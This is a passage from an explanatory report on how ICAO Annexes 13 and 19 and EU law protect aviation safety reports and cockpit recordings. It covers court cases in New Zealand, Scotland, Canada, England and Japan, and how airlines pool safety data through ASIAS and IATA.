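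Remedial action can include suspending or revoking a licence, and ICAO concedes that the person affected may see this as punishment. Under the manual, purely punitive action needs an exception, and the authority must be able to show a link between remedial action and safety. Suspending the controller's licence until a doctor gives clearance would easily meet that requirement, but a fixed 30-day suspension after the doctor had found nothing wrong probably would not. The American ban on using ASRS reports in enforcement is stricter in this respect.

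### Voluntary reports, mandatory reports and people named in them

Annex 19 requires states to protect material from voluntary reporting systems as a standard, but protecting material from mandatory systems is only a recommended practice. Two states could therefore treat the controller's report differently and both still meet its standards, if one made such reports compulsory and chose not to protect them.

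ICAO notes that a state may see no need to offer an incentive for a report that the law already requires. It also notes that a legal duty may not be enough to make people report, and that those who do may give few details, as Reynard also warned. The second argument is stronger when the report is the only evidence, because a state can punish the controller for staying silent only if it finds out about the blackout some other way.

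Routine flight data are protected separately, through Annex 6, which covers aircraft operations and applies the principles of Annex 19 to the sources of airlines' flight data analysis programmes. States can extend the same principles to other systems that record data automatically. They must also protect "ambient workplace recordings", such as those from cockpit voice recorders and those of background sound at a controller's desk. Annex 19 governs a cockpit recording when an airline uses it for safety management, and Annex 13 governs it when investigators use it after an accident.

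People who are named in a report but are not its source have less protection. Suppose the controller's report adds that a colleague took over in a hurry and gave one aircraft a wrong altitude, then corrected it. According to the manual, Annex 19 "does not provide protection to individuals or organizations mentioned in the report", although states can extend protection to them. The ban on using the report in proceedings may still help the colleague indirectly, because it covers proceedings against any employee. But the colleague has no claim to the protection that sources receive under Annex 19, so a controller may keep quiet to shield them, as the FAA feared in 1975.

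### The three exceptions

A competent authority can lift the protection on any of three grounds:

- **Serious misconduct:** facts and circumstances reasonably indicate that gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime may have caused the occurrence.
- **Justice:** the authority has reviewed the material and finds its release necessary for the proper administration of justice.
- **Safety:** the authority has reviewed the material and finds its release necessary for maintaining or improving safety.

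When the ground for release is justice or safety, the authority must also find that the benefits outweigh the likely harm, at home and abroad, to the future collection and availability of safety data and safety information. Unlike Annex 13, Appendix 3 does not require the authority to weigh benefits against harm when the ground is serious misconduct.

The threshold for serious misconduct is also low, because the authority need only find that such conduct "may have" caused the occurrence. National law defines gross negligence and wilful misconduct, but ICAO describes gross negligence in general terms as serious disregard of an obvious risk, whether or not the person fully appreciated it. The manual expects authorities to judge both by a civil standard rather than the more demanding criminal one.

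The authority often has to read the protected report to tell whether the conduct was grossly negligent, wilful or criminal. If our controller wrote that this was the third blackout in a month, and that the first two had gone unreported, that might be enough to end the protection. So the most candid reporters take the greatest risk. ICAO tries to reduce this risk by advising that the authority should be satisfied that it needs the material to make that judgment. This advice is in the manual but not in Appendix 3.

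The exception for justice works more like the balancing test. The authority first checks whether the same facts are available elsewhere, and if they are, it may refuse access without weighing the competing interests. Suppose an injured passenger sues the air traffic control provider over a later accident and demands all its safety files, hoping to find signs of carelessness. ICAO recommends that the law presume such files are protected from disclosure. The passenger would have to specify the information sought and show that it is relevant and unavailable from any other source. If the court still granted access to the reports on fainting, it should forbid the parties to publish them and close the relevant parts of the hearing.

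The safety exception matters when someone wants to release protected material more widely, since states may already use it to act on a hazard. The employer needs no exception to take the controller off duty or change the night shift. If the employer wanted to circulate the controller's account as a training example, the authority would have to weigh the lesson's value against the chance that colleagues would recognize the controller and stop reporting. The controller's consent would count in favour of release. Consent is the only factor Appendix 3 lists for the authority to take into account, whereas Annex 13 lists others.

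When material reaches the public, the state must either remove identifying details, for instance by summarizing or combining reports, or ensure that any personal information it releases complies with privacy law. Even then, if only one airline in a country flies a certain type of aircraft, the type alone identifies the airline.

### Who decides

Which body serves as the competent authority depends on who is asking and why. ICAO suggests a government department for freedom-of-information requests, a court or tribunal for litigation, and the aviation regulator when the regulator wants to act. A company can have its own competent authority for the files it holds. This might be its safety manager or a panel of managers and employee representatives. In some states the panel also includes a member from the regulator, much like an American ASAP committee.

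Appendix 3 doesn't require the competent authority to be independent of whoever wants the material. Under the manual, a judicial, administrative or prosecutorial authority is expected to decide most cases of suspected serious misconduct, so a prosecutor could rule on access to evidence for a prosecution. The *Safety management system sample manual* from CASA, the Australian regulator, lists state and federal police as possible competent authorities, along with courts and the company's safety manager. A pilot would have good reason to trust a judge's decision more than a police officer's.

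Annex 19 recommends that aviation authorities and the justice system agree in advance on how they will handle such requests, so that reporters have some idea of what to expect. Reporters can learn little from precedent so far. ICAO has a web page for competent authorities' decisions under Annex 19, but it lists none. ICAO published its detailed manual on accident records in 2016 but did not plan to publish the companion volume on Annex 19 until the last quarter of 2026.

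### How the European Union protects reporters

The same web page lists Regulation 376/2014 first among its examples of national and regional laws. The regulation has applied directly in every European Union member state since November 2015. It treats voluntary and mandatory reports alike and protects both the reporter and the people named in the report.

The EU's basic limit on use resembles that of Annex 19. Member states, companies and the EU's aviation safety agency may not use information on occurrences to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose other than aviation safety. Within a company, designated staff handle the reports independently and may give names to other staff only where an investigation absolutely requires it. States may not record names in their national databases. A later section describes the European database that combines these records.

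In the EU, employers may not subject employees or contractors to "any prejudice" because of what a reporter has disclosed. If the controller and the colleague who gave the wrong altitude worked there, their employer could not dismiss, demote or fine either of them because of the report. The employer could still act on what it learned independently, such as from replaying the radio recording after a pilot complained. To keep this protection, the colleague would also have to report the error if the law required it.

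Each company must adopt internal rules on just culture after consulting staff representatives. Every member state must designate a body that employees can complain to if an employer breaks the rules, and nobody may penalize them for complaining. States must also set penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Annex 19 contains no comparable complaints procedure.

The regulation's protection ends only for wilful misconduct or for the extreme lack of care described in the first section, and that lack of care must also have caused foreseeable damage to a person or property or seriously compromised aviation safety. This test is harder to meet than the one in Annex 19, which requires only a reasonable indication of gross negligence. The regulation has a rule against starting proceedings over inadvertent breaches, and member states may apply it without either exception.

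The EU regulation is less protective than Annex 19 in criminal and civil courts. If a state brings disciplinary or administrative proceedings, it may not use a report against the reporter or anyone the report names. Member states may add the same protection for criminal and civil cases but are not required to. Annex 19 covers all four kinds of proceedings unless an exception applies. However, the EU requires advance arrangements between aviation authorities and the justice system, which Annex 19 only recommends.

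The preamble also covers the officials who read the reports. A warning that looked minor may seem obvious after an accident, and an analyst who set it aside might fear prosecution. Member states should therefore not bring proceedings against these officials for decisions that were reasonable given the information available at the time, subject to national criminal law. Annex 19 has no equivalent provision, even though fear of prosecution may tempt analysts to leave doubts out of the file.

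### What Amendment 2 changed

Amendment 2, which the ICAO Council adopted on 23 June 2025, has applied since 26 November 2026. It changed the purpose of Chapter 5 from keeping safety data and safety information available to helping states develop "safety intelligence". The foreword refers to a definition of this term, but the definitions chapter does not contain one. ICAO appears to use the term to mean conclusions from analysis that help officials and managers decide what to do, such as which shifts or airports to inspect first.

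States must now collect data proactively as well as after something has gone wrong, and feed mandatory reports into an integrated system. They must also classify reports in line with standardized terms so that analysts can compare the reports; this was previously only a recommendation. They must study practices that produced good results too. ICAO has published a *Safety Intelligence Manual* to help states, and expects them to need two to five years to change their regulations and put a strategy in place.

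The amendment left the prohibitions and the three exceptions essentially unchanged. This may leave a gap, because Appendix 3 protects safety data, safety information and their sources but does not mention safety intelligence. A court would probably treat most intelligence as a form of safety information, since both come from processed data, but without a definition a lawyer could argue otherwise.

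Amendment 2 changed the rules on sharing more. States previously had to promote networks for sharing safety information "unless national law provides otherwise". The amendment removes that exception, and states must now facilitate timely sharing or exchange, provided that measures are in place to ensure that recipients use the information only for safety. Under a new recommendation, states should also promote the sharing of safety information and safety intelligence among companies on the same condition. ICAO uses "sharing" to mean giving information and "exchange" to mean giving information and receiving some in return.

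If a state's analysis reveals a safety matter that it considers of interest to other states, it must also forward the information to them as soon as possible. Before sharing, the states must agree on the level of protection and the conditions of use, in line with Appendix 3. Annex 19 offers no solution if they cannot agree, so two states that distrust each other could both acknowledge the duty and still share nothing.

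ICAO says that under such an agreement, the recipient should not use the information for economic advantage or to harm the state that supplied it, or that state's airlines, officials or citizens. Sharing must also comply with national laws on state secrets, trade secrets and personal data, which gives a reluctant government ample grounds to withhold information. Two states could write these terms into the agreement that governs flights between them, and apply them provisionally before ratification.

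### The two Annexes compared

Once an Annex 13 investigation begins, the records listed in its paragraph 5.12 come under Annex 13 instead of Annex 19, and they remain under Annex 13 after the final report. Annex 19 continues to protect the sources of routine flight data programmes throughout.

| | Annex 13 | Annex 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered | A fixed list of investigation records | Data and information from voluntary reports, and from mandatory ones if the state follows the recommendation |
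| Permitted use | Investigating accidents and incidents | Maintaining or improving safety, including action on a licence |
| Signs of gross negligence | One of nine factors to weigh | Grounds for an exception without any weighing |
| Other grounds for release | The benefit outweighs the harm to this and future investigations | Justice or safety requires release, and the benefit outweighs the harm to future data collection |
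| Release to the public | Never for cockpit audio and images; the balancing test for other records | Only under an exception, without identifying details or in line with privacy law |
| Dealings between states | Participants need the lead state's consent to release material | States agree on protection and conditions before sharing |

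## Do states and courts keep these promises?

Under Annexes 13 and 19, governments owe duties to other governments. The prosecutor who wants a cockpit recording and the judge who decides whether to release it both follow national law. If the legislature has never written the ICAO standard into that law, the prosecutor can usually ignore it.

In June 1995 an Ansett New Zealand Dash 8 crashed near Palmerston North, killing three passengers and a flight attendant. The police were considering manslaughter charges against the pilots and asked for the cockpit voice recording, but accident investigators refused to release it. In 1997 New Zealand's Court of Appeal ruled for the police. The New Zealand Ombudsman's *Requests for tape and transcript of pilot communications to air traffic control* explains that the Chicago Convention is part of New Zealand law only where legislation gives it effect,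 and no legislation had given effect to its protection of recordings. After the ruling, the police obtained the recording with a search warrant, according to a pilots' union statement in Scoop's *International Pilot Union Welcome NZ Cockpit Move*.

In September 1999 New Zealand passed a law against using flight recorders in criminal or civil proceedings against pilots. The captain of the Dash 8 still stood trial and was acquitted of all charges, according to the case summary *DH8A, Ansett, Palmerston North NZ, 1995*.

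A state may also decide openly not to follow a standard. Under Article 38 of the convention, a state that finds it impracticable to comply or wants a different rule must immediately notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO then informs the other states. Foreign airlines and investigators can then know what to expect, but the notice gives a pilot no protection, and the convention sets no penalty for the departure itself. Governments can take a dispute about the convention to ICAO's Council, but a pilot or controller whose confidential statement reaches a prosecutor has no ICAO court to appeal to.

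### What the audits measure

ICAO audits its members using a standard list of questions about each state's laws, institutions and practices. One question is whether primary legislation, meaning an act of the legislature rather than a ministry's regulation, bars the disclosure of cockpit recordings for purposes other than accident investigation. According to an ICAO presentation from October 2020, 48.91 per cent of audited states had legislation that satisfied the auditors on this question, which would match 90 states out of 184.

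In 2020, about half of the audited states lacked a law that ICAO considered adequate to protect the record to which Annex 13 gives the most protection. The figure combines audits from different years, and some states may have legislated since.

The auditors assessed states' laws but not how those laws worked in practice. A state can satisfy the auditors even if its judges regularly release recordings, because Annex 13 allows release after a balancing test. In a state with no such law, prosecutors may never have asked for a recording. Court rulings are better evidence of how well pilots are protected in practice, although they cover only the disputes that reached court.

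### The Super Puma off Shetland

On 23 August 2013 a Super Puma helicopter carrying 16 passengers and two pilots from a North Sea drilling platform crashed into the sea while approaching Sumburgh Airport in Shetland. Four passengers died. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) recovered the recorder, which held two hours of cockpit audio and 78 hours of flight data. That October the AAIB reported that it had so far found no technical fault that could have caused the crash, so the crew's performance was an obvious line of inquiry.

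The Scottish police asked the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator, for an opinion on how the pilots had flown. The regulator replied that its opinion would be useful only if its experts had the recorder. The Lord Advocate, who heads Scotland's prosecution service and is responsible for investigating sudden deaths, requested the recorder. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) would not hand it over without a court order, which the two pilots and their union opposed. The helicopter's operator had already sent flight data to the police, and the AAIB thought that doing so broke European law.

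Lord Jones (2015), in *Frank Mulholland QC, The Lord Advocate*, granted the order. British regulations allowed him to do so only if the interests of justice outweighed any harm to this investigation or future ones. He readily accepted the benefits, since four people had died and the experts needed the data.

On the question of harm, Lord Jones distinguished between recorders and witnesses. Investigators can require a witness to make a statement, but they need the witness's cooperation to get a full one. He thought a court might well refuse a prosecutor's request for such a statement. Recorders are compulsory, and a crew that fails to keep one running commits an offence, so he thought it inherently unlikely that qualified pilots would switch one off.

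The AAIB's chief inspector, Keith Conradi, had warned that pilots might be tempted to disable recorders if investigators routinely had to surrender recordings. He said pilots had often done so in the early 1970s, when the equipment was new, but did so less as they came to trust the protections. The judge, Lord Jones, called this anecdotal evidence "unimpressive". The regulator's head of flight operations knew of no research suggesting that pilots would react this way. The judge also learned that in 20 years the Lord Advocate had not sought the recorders from any of four other fatal accidents in Scotland, so disclosure was hardly routine.

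He concluded that release would not harm this or any future investigation, so he had nothing to weigh against the benefits. That went further than the evidence, which did not show whether pilots would react. He also stressed that his decision set no precedent, but the investigators were worried about the combined effect of many such decisions. Each judge in a series could reasonably find that one more release would make no difference.

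He set strict conditions. Only prosecutors, police and their chosen experts could have the material, and the experts had to keep their results confidential. Before using the audio in a trial or a public inquiry into the deaths, prosecutors had to remove anything irrelevant, especially private conversation.

### Air Canada Flight 624

The Canadian case was a civil lawsuit for damages. On a snowy night in March 2015, an Air Canada Airbus A320 from Toronto hit the ground about 740 feet short of the runway at Halifax and slid to a stop. All 138 people on board survived, and 25 went to hospital. The Transportation Safety Board, Canada's investigation authority, attributed the accident to factors including poor visibility, the airline's procedures and the crew's decisions. Its public report quoted the cockpit voice recording.

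Passengers brought a class action against the airline, its pilots, Airbus, the airport and others. When lawyers questioned the pilots before trial, the pilots could not remember important details, such as whether they had received weather updates or discussed diverting to another airport. Airbus, which blamed the airline and its crew, asked for the recording, and the passengers supported the request. The Board, Air Canada and the pilots opposed it.

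Canadian law makes cockpit recordings privileged, so nobody has to produce one in legal proceedings unless a court or coroner finds that the public interest in the proper administration of justice outweighs the privilege and orders its release. A judge in Nova Scotia listened to one recording in private and ordered the Transportation Safety Board to give it to the parties in a lawsuit, on conditions that included destroying it when the case was over. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven to two in *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll‑Byrne* (2022).

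The majority's decision depended on whether the recording was necessary. A cockpit recording will nearly always be relevant and reliable, so the privilege would protect very little if those qualities were enough to justify disclosure. Whoever wants the recording must show that it bears on a central issue and that the same evidence cannot reasonably be obtained another way, such as by using the investigators' report to refresh the pilots' memories. The judge relied on a chart from Airbus that compared the gaps in the pilots' testimony with passages in the Board's report. The Board showed that other evidence could fill some of the gaps but not the important ones. The Board had also quoted the recording to explain the accident to the public, which helped Airbus show that the recording probably contained the missing evidence.

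The majority considered privacy and safety as reasons against release. It thought a judge could protect privacy by removing personal conversation. There should be little of this near landing, because crews may not discuss personal matters below 10,000 feet. The majority accepted that pilots might speak less freely if courts released recordings more often, but warned that this risk was easy to exaggerate.

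The Board also raised the possibility that crews would erase recordings. Its chief operating officer described "a number" of cases in recent years in which pilots might have done so, though it was unclear whether they had meant to. The majority gave this no weight. It found the threat undocumented and objected in principle to granting people a privilege because they might otherwise break the law.

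The dissenting judges agreed with much of the test but thought the Nova Scotia judge had misapplied it. They said he had not identified which questions only the recording could answer, had said nothing specific about safety, and had given extra weight to the case being a class action. The majority agreed that the class action was irrelevant but found that it had not affected the result. None of the nine judges had heard the recording. The majority deferred to the Nova Scotia judge, the only one who had, while the dissenters would have sent the case to a different judge.

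A Canadian pilot therefore cannot know in advance whether a recording will reach a civil court. The decision depends partly on how much the crew remembers, because clear memories leave fewer gaps for the recording to fill. But Canadian law prohibits using the recording in disciplinary proceedings against the pilot, and the judge repeated that prohibition in the order.

### The Norfolk coroner

The English case had the opposite outcome. On the evening of 13 March 2014 a helicopter took off in dense fog from the grounds of Gillingham Hall in Norfolk and crashed, killing its owner, another passenger and both pilots. The AAIB (2015) used the helicopter's combined voice and data recorder to help reconstruct the flight. The commander had briefed a vertical departure, but the helicopter pitched further and further nose-down until it hit the ground.

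The Norfolk coroner, who had to establish how the four had died, ordered the AAIB to produce the recording, a full transcript or both. When it did not, she fined its chief investigator £100, according to *Shoreham*, an article by the law firm Hill Dickinson. The transport secretary, whose department includes the AAIB, took the matter to the High Court. In September 2016 the court cancelled the coroner's orders and the fines. According to New Law Journal's *Coroner* (2016), it did so because only the High Court had the power to order this kind of disclosure.

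A 2009 law had given coroners a general power to demand documents, but that power did not cover a protected recording. The coroner was not the competent authority under Annex 13, so the recording's potential usefulness to her did not decide the case. The judges also commented on the wider role of coroners, saying that a coroner should not normally repeat work that specialist investigators have already done. UK Inquest Law Blog's *There is no public interest in having unnecessary duplication of Investigations* took its title from that part of the ruling.

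English courts have since applied the protection firmly. In 2015 a pilot survived a crash at the Shoreham airshow and later stood trial, where the prosecution used a recording from his cockpit. The BBC asked for a copy so that it could report the case more accurately, but the High Court refused in *The British Broadcasting Corporation and Another v The Secretary of State* (2019). British regulations did not yet contain the full international restriction on republishing such material, but the court interpreted them consistently with the country's international obligations. An ICAO standard can therefore influence a judge even where national law is incomplete, although it did not help the Ansett pilots.

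In 2022 the same court heard the case of a coroner who wanted to use protected material from the Shoreham investigation in an inquest. The material had already come out in public at the criminal trial, but UK Inquest Law Blog's *A Coroner may not use protected material from an aircrash investigation* reports that the coroner still could not use it.

Families can still learn why an aircraft crashed. After a helicopter crashed outside Leicester City's football stadium, AAIB inspectors told the inquest jury that a bearing in the tail rotor had seized and made the aircraft uncontrollable. *Conclusion of inquest into Leicester City helicopter crash* (2025), published by 1 Crown Office Row, the chambers of the AAIB's barrister, records that the jury adopted the investigators' conclusions, as the coroner had directed, and noted that the pilot had taken every appropriate action available. The jury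 could question the inspectors' reasoning, but it was not there to investigate the crash again.

### Convicted for a near collision

The Canadian and British disputes were about evidence, but in Japan prosecutors sought to punish the kind of mistake that just culture is meant to cover. On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided off the coast of Shizuoka after air traffic controllers confused their flight numbers. Nobody died, but dozens of people on one of the jets were injured. Prosecutors charged two controllers, Hideki Hachitani and Yasuko Momii, with professional negligence.

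The Tokyo District Court acquitted both controllers. Its presiding judge found that they could not have foreseen the danger and that the confusion of flight numbers had not caused the near miss, according to The Japan Times' *Controllers acquitted in '01 near miss* (2006). The Tokyo High Court reversed the verdict in April 2008, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions by four votes to one in October 2010. The Japan Times' *Making the skies safe for air travel* (2010) notes that even the majority did not consider the two controllers solely responsible.

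Momii received a suspended prison sentence of 18 months and Hachitani one of 12 months. The Japan Times' *Air traffic controllers' guilty verdicts final* (2010) reports that both also lost their jobs, as the rules for public servants required. The outcome was much heavier than in the Dutch prosecution over the Schiphol near miss, where the appeal judges imposed no sentence.

Flight Safety Foundation and the international federations of pilots and controllers jointly condemned the High Court's ruling, objecting that neither controller had intended any wrong (ATC Network, *Front line operators and Flight Safety Foundation criticize the conviction*). Flight International reported after the Supreme Court's decision that the controllers' federation also opposed courts using information from an official safety investigation as evidence for the prosecution, because people would then stop cooperating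 with investigators. A controller who confuses two flight numbers and notices in time has good reason to report it, but after the Japanese convictions also had reason to wonder how a court would treat the report.

### Secrecy and justice

The first argument for openness is that some people have no other way to prove what happened. A captain accused of manslaughter may need the recording to show that the crew did everything right. An injured passenger may have to prove negligence against an airline that knows far more about its own operation. In 1981, before Parliament created the privilege, a Canadian inquiry into aviation safety warned that absolute secrecy could deprive such a passenger of "the only evidence available" about the cause, as the Supreme Court of Canada recalled. The surviving pilots in the Super Puma case had given statements to the police, but the Lord Advocate argued that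 without the recorder a court might have to rely on an incomplete or mistaken account, and the public might lose confidence in the result.

Secrecy can also protect institutions. Air Canada opposed the release of a recording that might have helped prove claims about its pilots and their training. The AAIB belongs to the government department responsible for transport, so a family that suspects a failure of government must trust one part of the department to expose another. Neither example shows that anybody hid wrongdoing, but even honest investigators make mistakes, and these are less likely to come to light if no outsider may examine the original evidence.

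The investigators reply that a trial helps the people in one case, whereas losing a frank witness may harm future passengers. They have some evidence for this. Lord Jones quoted a 2009 European Commission assessment that described what happened after two aircraft collided on a runway in Milan. Witnesses made themselves unavailable to safety investigators during a judicial inquiry, and a magistrate seized recording equipment that the investigators needed. The assessment also cited the fall in Dutch controllers' reports after the Schiphol prosecution.

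The people in both examples feared prosecution, so neither example shows that releasing a record has the same effect on its own. The Milan witnesses might have stayed away even if the law had sealed every investigation file, because they could still have incriminated themselves in other ways.

The evidence about recorders is weaker still. Flight International reported that after the Ansett ruling, some foreign pilots said they would turn off their voice recorders in New Zealand's airspace, but they said this in anger, and it does not prove that they did so. Conradi's recollections were 40 years old, and the Canadian Board could not tell deliberate erasure from accidental erasure. A better test would compare how often recordings were missing, or witnesses refused interviews, before and after a court ordered disclosure. Investigators are best placed to collect those figures.

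Supporters of openness have no better data. The Scottish and Canadian judges reasonably assumed that a more complete record produces a fairer result, but that assumption does not show how often a released recording changes a verdict or settlement. The New Zealand police fought for two years to obtain the Ansett recording, and the captain was acquitted.

On this evidence, the argument for secrecy is strongest for witness statements and voluntary reports, because people can decline to give them. But Annex 13 gives its strictest protection to cockpit recordings, which are compulsory. Pilots' privacy may justify that choice, since few other workers have a microphone running throughout their shift. The fear that recordings would disappear is a much weaker justification, and both courts that closely examined it rejected it.

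## How do airlines and states share safety data across borders?

Governments and airlines seldom share raw safety data abroad. They usually share conclusions drawn from it, such as a recommendation after an accident or an average across many airlines. The two partial exceptions are European Union states, which pool individual reports, and airlines in many countries, which send detailed flight data to their trade association, the International Air Transport Association (IATA).

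| Channel | What it carries | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety recommendations | A proposed change and the reasons for it | Whoever could make the change, in any country |
| ADREP | Coded summaries of accidents and some incidents | ICAO |
| European Central Repository | Individual occurrence reports without names | Regulators and investigators in the EU |
| ASIAS | Pooled results, mainly from US operators | Members, and some foreign safety groups |
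| IATA's data programmes | Airlines' flight data and incident reports, which IATA pools | Participating airlines |
| ICASS | Experience of running confidential reporting systems | National reporting systems |

### Reports and recommendations between states

After an accident, investigators can send recommendations to any country whose authorities could help prevent another. In the earlier example of a Brazilian-built airliner that crashed in Kenya, Kenyan investigators who found a faulty valve could send a recommendation to the Brazilian regulator. Brazil would not have to accept it, but under Annex 13 it would have 90 days to tell Kenya what it had done or planned to do, or why it would do nothing.

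Kenya would also report the crash to ICAO's Accident/Incident Data Reporting system (ADREP). If an aircraft has a maximum mass of more than 2,250 kilograms, the state leading the investigation sends ICAO a preliminary report within 30 days of the accident and a data report when the investigation ends. States must report incidents only if they investigate them and the aircraft is over 5,700 kilograms. The data report uses standard codes for details such as aircraft type and phase of flight, so analysts can compare accidents from countries that work in different languages. ADREP therefore gives ICAO a good deal of information about crashes but little about everyday errors.

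The European Central Repository holds far more of that everyday material. Under the EU's regulation on occurrence reporting, each member state must send its reports there within 30 days of entering them in its national database. Aviation regulators and accident investigators throughout the EU can read them online. A Portuguese analyst who suspects a fault in an aircraft type can search Finnish reports without waiting for a Finnish colleague to notice it too. Airlines, manufacturers and foreign authorities lack this access but can request particular information. EU states probably share more than others because a single law, enforceable in EU courts, requires them to share and restricts what recipients may do with the reports.

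No such arrangement links the confidential systems modelled on ASRS. The International Confidential Aviation Safety Systems Group (ICASS) mainly promotes the method of confidential reporting. NASA lists British, Canadian and Australian systems that began in the 1980s, followed by Japan's in 1999 and South Korea's and Taiwan's in 2000. China has had the Sino Confidential Aviation Safety System since 2004, so the United States and China both have systems based on the same model. But the list does not show how many reports Chinese pilots file or how well the system protects them.

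People abroad can search the public ASRS database themselves, and they rarely ask NASA's staff to do it for them. Of the 230 searches the staff ran on request between 2014 and 2023, six were for foreign organizations.

### How ASIAS pools airlines' data

In August 2006 a Comair regional jet tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. FAA analysts later searched 5.4 million records, mostly from ASRS and government accident databases, and found 116 earlier events in which crews had used or tried to use the wrong runway. Most of the evidence was already in databases the FAA could search, so the agency had partly failed to analyse what it had. But an airline that looked only at its own flights could not have seen the pattern. Jay Pardee, an FAA official, said in AeroSafety World's *Preventive Fusion* (2008) that probably no single airline's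 database would have revealed more than one of these events.

In October 2007 the FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which combines airlines' confidential data with public records. MITRE, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the FAA, is the trusted intermediary. At first the airlines kept their source data and sent MITRE only de-identified totals. By 2013 they were sending it flight data and employees' reports after removing the names of crews and companies. In 2015 they agreed to let analysts link different records of the same flight, such as a pilot's report and the radar track. These steps took eight years even though the companies were in one country and had the same regulator.

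ASIAS began with seven airlines and now has 45 commercial airlines, 161 general aviation and on-demand operators and 17 helicopter operators. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) reported that ASIAS held data from more than 9 million flights and 136,000 employee reports. Member airlines at the time accounted for 95 per cent of US airline operations, but ASIAS had flight data for only about 41 per cent. Some members had no programme for collecting flight data, and some older aircraft lacked the equipment. One airline captured only 60 to 75 per cent of its data each month because it had too few maintenance staff to download the rest.

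By December 2023, IATA's international pool held data from 15 million flights by 7,500 aircraft, with hundreds of measurements per second from each flight, according to IATA (2023). The wider programme, which also collects incident reports, had 198 contributing airlines.

### The terms of two pools

CANSO, whose members are air traffic control providers, has published rules for the safety data they share with one another. The table compares these rules with the terms of ASIAS.

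| | ASIAS | CANSO |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | MITRE, under an agreement with each operator | A third-party "data steward" |
| Who owns the data | The contributor | The contributor |
| Who may query it | Analysts, for studies that a board from government and industry has approved; members see their own data and pooled figures | Approved individuals |
| Contributors needed before a result appears | No published minimum | A "sufficient number" to prevent anyone from identifying a provider |
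| Permitted uses | Finding, monitoring and reducing system-wide safety problems; no punitive use | Improving safety; no regulatory, commercial, competitive, punitive or legal use |
| Penalty for breach | None in the published principles | None in the published rules |

The agreements that MITRE signs with individual operators may add penalties for misuse. Otherwise, an airline's main remedy is to stop contributing. Because ASIAS is voluntary, many members could leave after one serious breach. But an airline that leaves cannot take back information that others have already seen, and private rules like CANSO's do not by themselves stop a court from ordering disclosure.

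The FAA's own inspectors have had little access to the confidential data. In 2013 the agency had about 70 accounts with access to it, mostly for people who ran ASIAS or worked on its studies. The inspectors who oversee airlines generally could not see even national trends. When the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General surveyed inspectors and the analysts who support them, 216 of the 292 respondents who knew about ASIAS thought that access to such trends would improve oversight. The FAA agreed to give inspectors de-identified trends but had already postponed doing so from 2010 to 2015.

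Accident investigators also face restrictions. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB can request pooled data only after an accident in the United States involving an American airline, and it needs the ASIAS board's permission to publish any of it. Paul Morell, a US Airways safety executive who co-chaired that board, explained the limits in *Sharing the Wealth* (Rosenkrans, 2013). If ice in the fuel system caused an accident, the NTSB could probably compare it with other airlines' experience. If a crew had been slow to raise the spoilers, the wing panels that help an aircraft stop, the NTSB could not use the pool to compare them with other crews. That comparison might help explain the accident, but it would also use the airlines' data as evidence about the crew's performance.

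ASIAS describes a long effort to reduce the risk of collision between aircraft approaching two parallel runways at Denver. In 2022, its analysis helped persuade the FAA and the industry to adopt an approach to one of the runways at an angle of three degrees, which keeps the aircraft further apart.

### An invented comparison

An approach is unstable if the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise not ready to land when it is close to the ground. Suppose Northlake Air, the fictitious airline from the earlier example, reviews three months of its own flight data.

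| | Approaches | Unstable | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northlake, all airports | 50,000 | 1,100 | 2.2% |
| Northlake, Carver Field | 2,000 | 90 | 4.5% |

Northlake can see that it does badly at Carver Field, but it can't see why. The airport may be difficult for everyone, perhaps because controllers keep arriving aircraft high for too long. Morell described the same uncertainty at US Airways: "am I the only one that has that problem?"

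Northlake then looks up the pooled rate for Carver Field, which is 2.0 per cent. This average includes Northlake's own flights, so it understates the gap between Northlake and the other airlines. According to published schedules, pool members made about 12,000 approaches there in the same period, so about 240 were unstable. Subtracting Northlake's 90 leaves the other airlines with 150 unstable approaches in 10,000, or 1.5 per cent, which is a third of Northlake's rate.

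The airline now has good reason to examine its own procedures. It might find that its crews slow down too late because the company's notes for Carver Field advise them to keep speed up. It could correct the notes and compare the rates again three months later. It should also check whether the difference comes from its type of aircraft or from a different definition of "unstable". If the pooled rate had been 4.6 per cent, Northlake would have had more reason to suspect the airport's procedures and ask for a joint study.

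Northlake has learned nothing about any particular rival, as long as several other airlines fly to Carver Field. If only one did, the 1.5 per cent would be that airline's exact rate. Pools therefore need a minimum number of contributors, but a minimum may not be enough. If one of five rivals made 9,000 of the 10,000 approaches, the figure would mostly reflect that airline's rate.

### Why competitors take part

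A crash can hurt airlines that had nothing to do with it. After two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed in 2018 and 2019, regulators around the world grounded the model, even at airlines that had never had an accident with it. Passengers may also become afraid to fly with any airline.

Competing operators often have the same problems because they fly the same aircraft to the same airports. Premium on Safety (2013) reported that direct competitors quite often worked together on difficult approaches and departures, and on problems with a particular type of aircraft. They all benefit when a confusing chart is corrected. Small operators gain most from pooling data because many produce too little to understand their own risks, according to *Safety Data Sharing* from the US National Business Aviation Association (NBAA).

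Airlines also have a long-standing understanding that they do not compete on safety, and they rarely advertise that they have fewer crashes than a rival. A data pool could hardly survive without this understanding, because if one member used its low rate of unstable approaches to sell tickets, the others would have good reason to stop contributing.

Airlines that share no data still get some of the benefits, such as corrected charts, so each airline has a reason to leave the sharing to others. The pools counter this by offering members extra benefits. ASIAS is free to join and gives members access to its benchmarks, and IATA offers bigger savings on data subscriptions to airlines that contribute to more of its programmes.

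### Regional pools in Asia

Asia has no common aviation regulator, and each state oversees its own airspace and airlines. Early research for AP-SHARE, a regional project, found that near-collisions were more common where one country's airspace meets another's, according to MITRE's *Asia Pacific Nations Collaborate to Improve Aviation Safety*.

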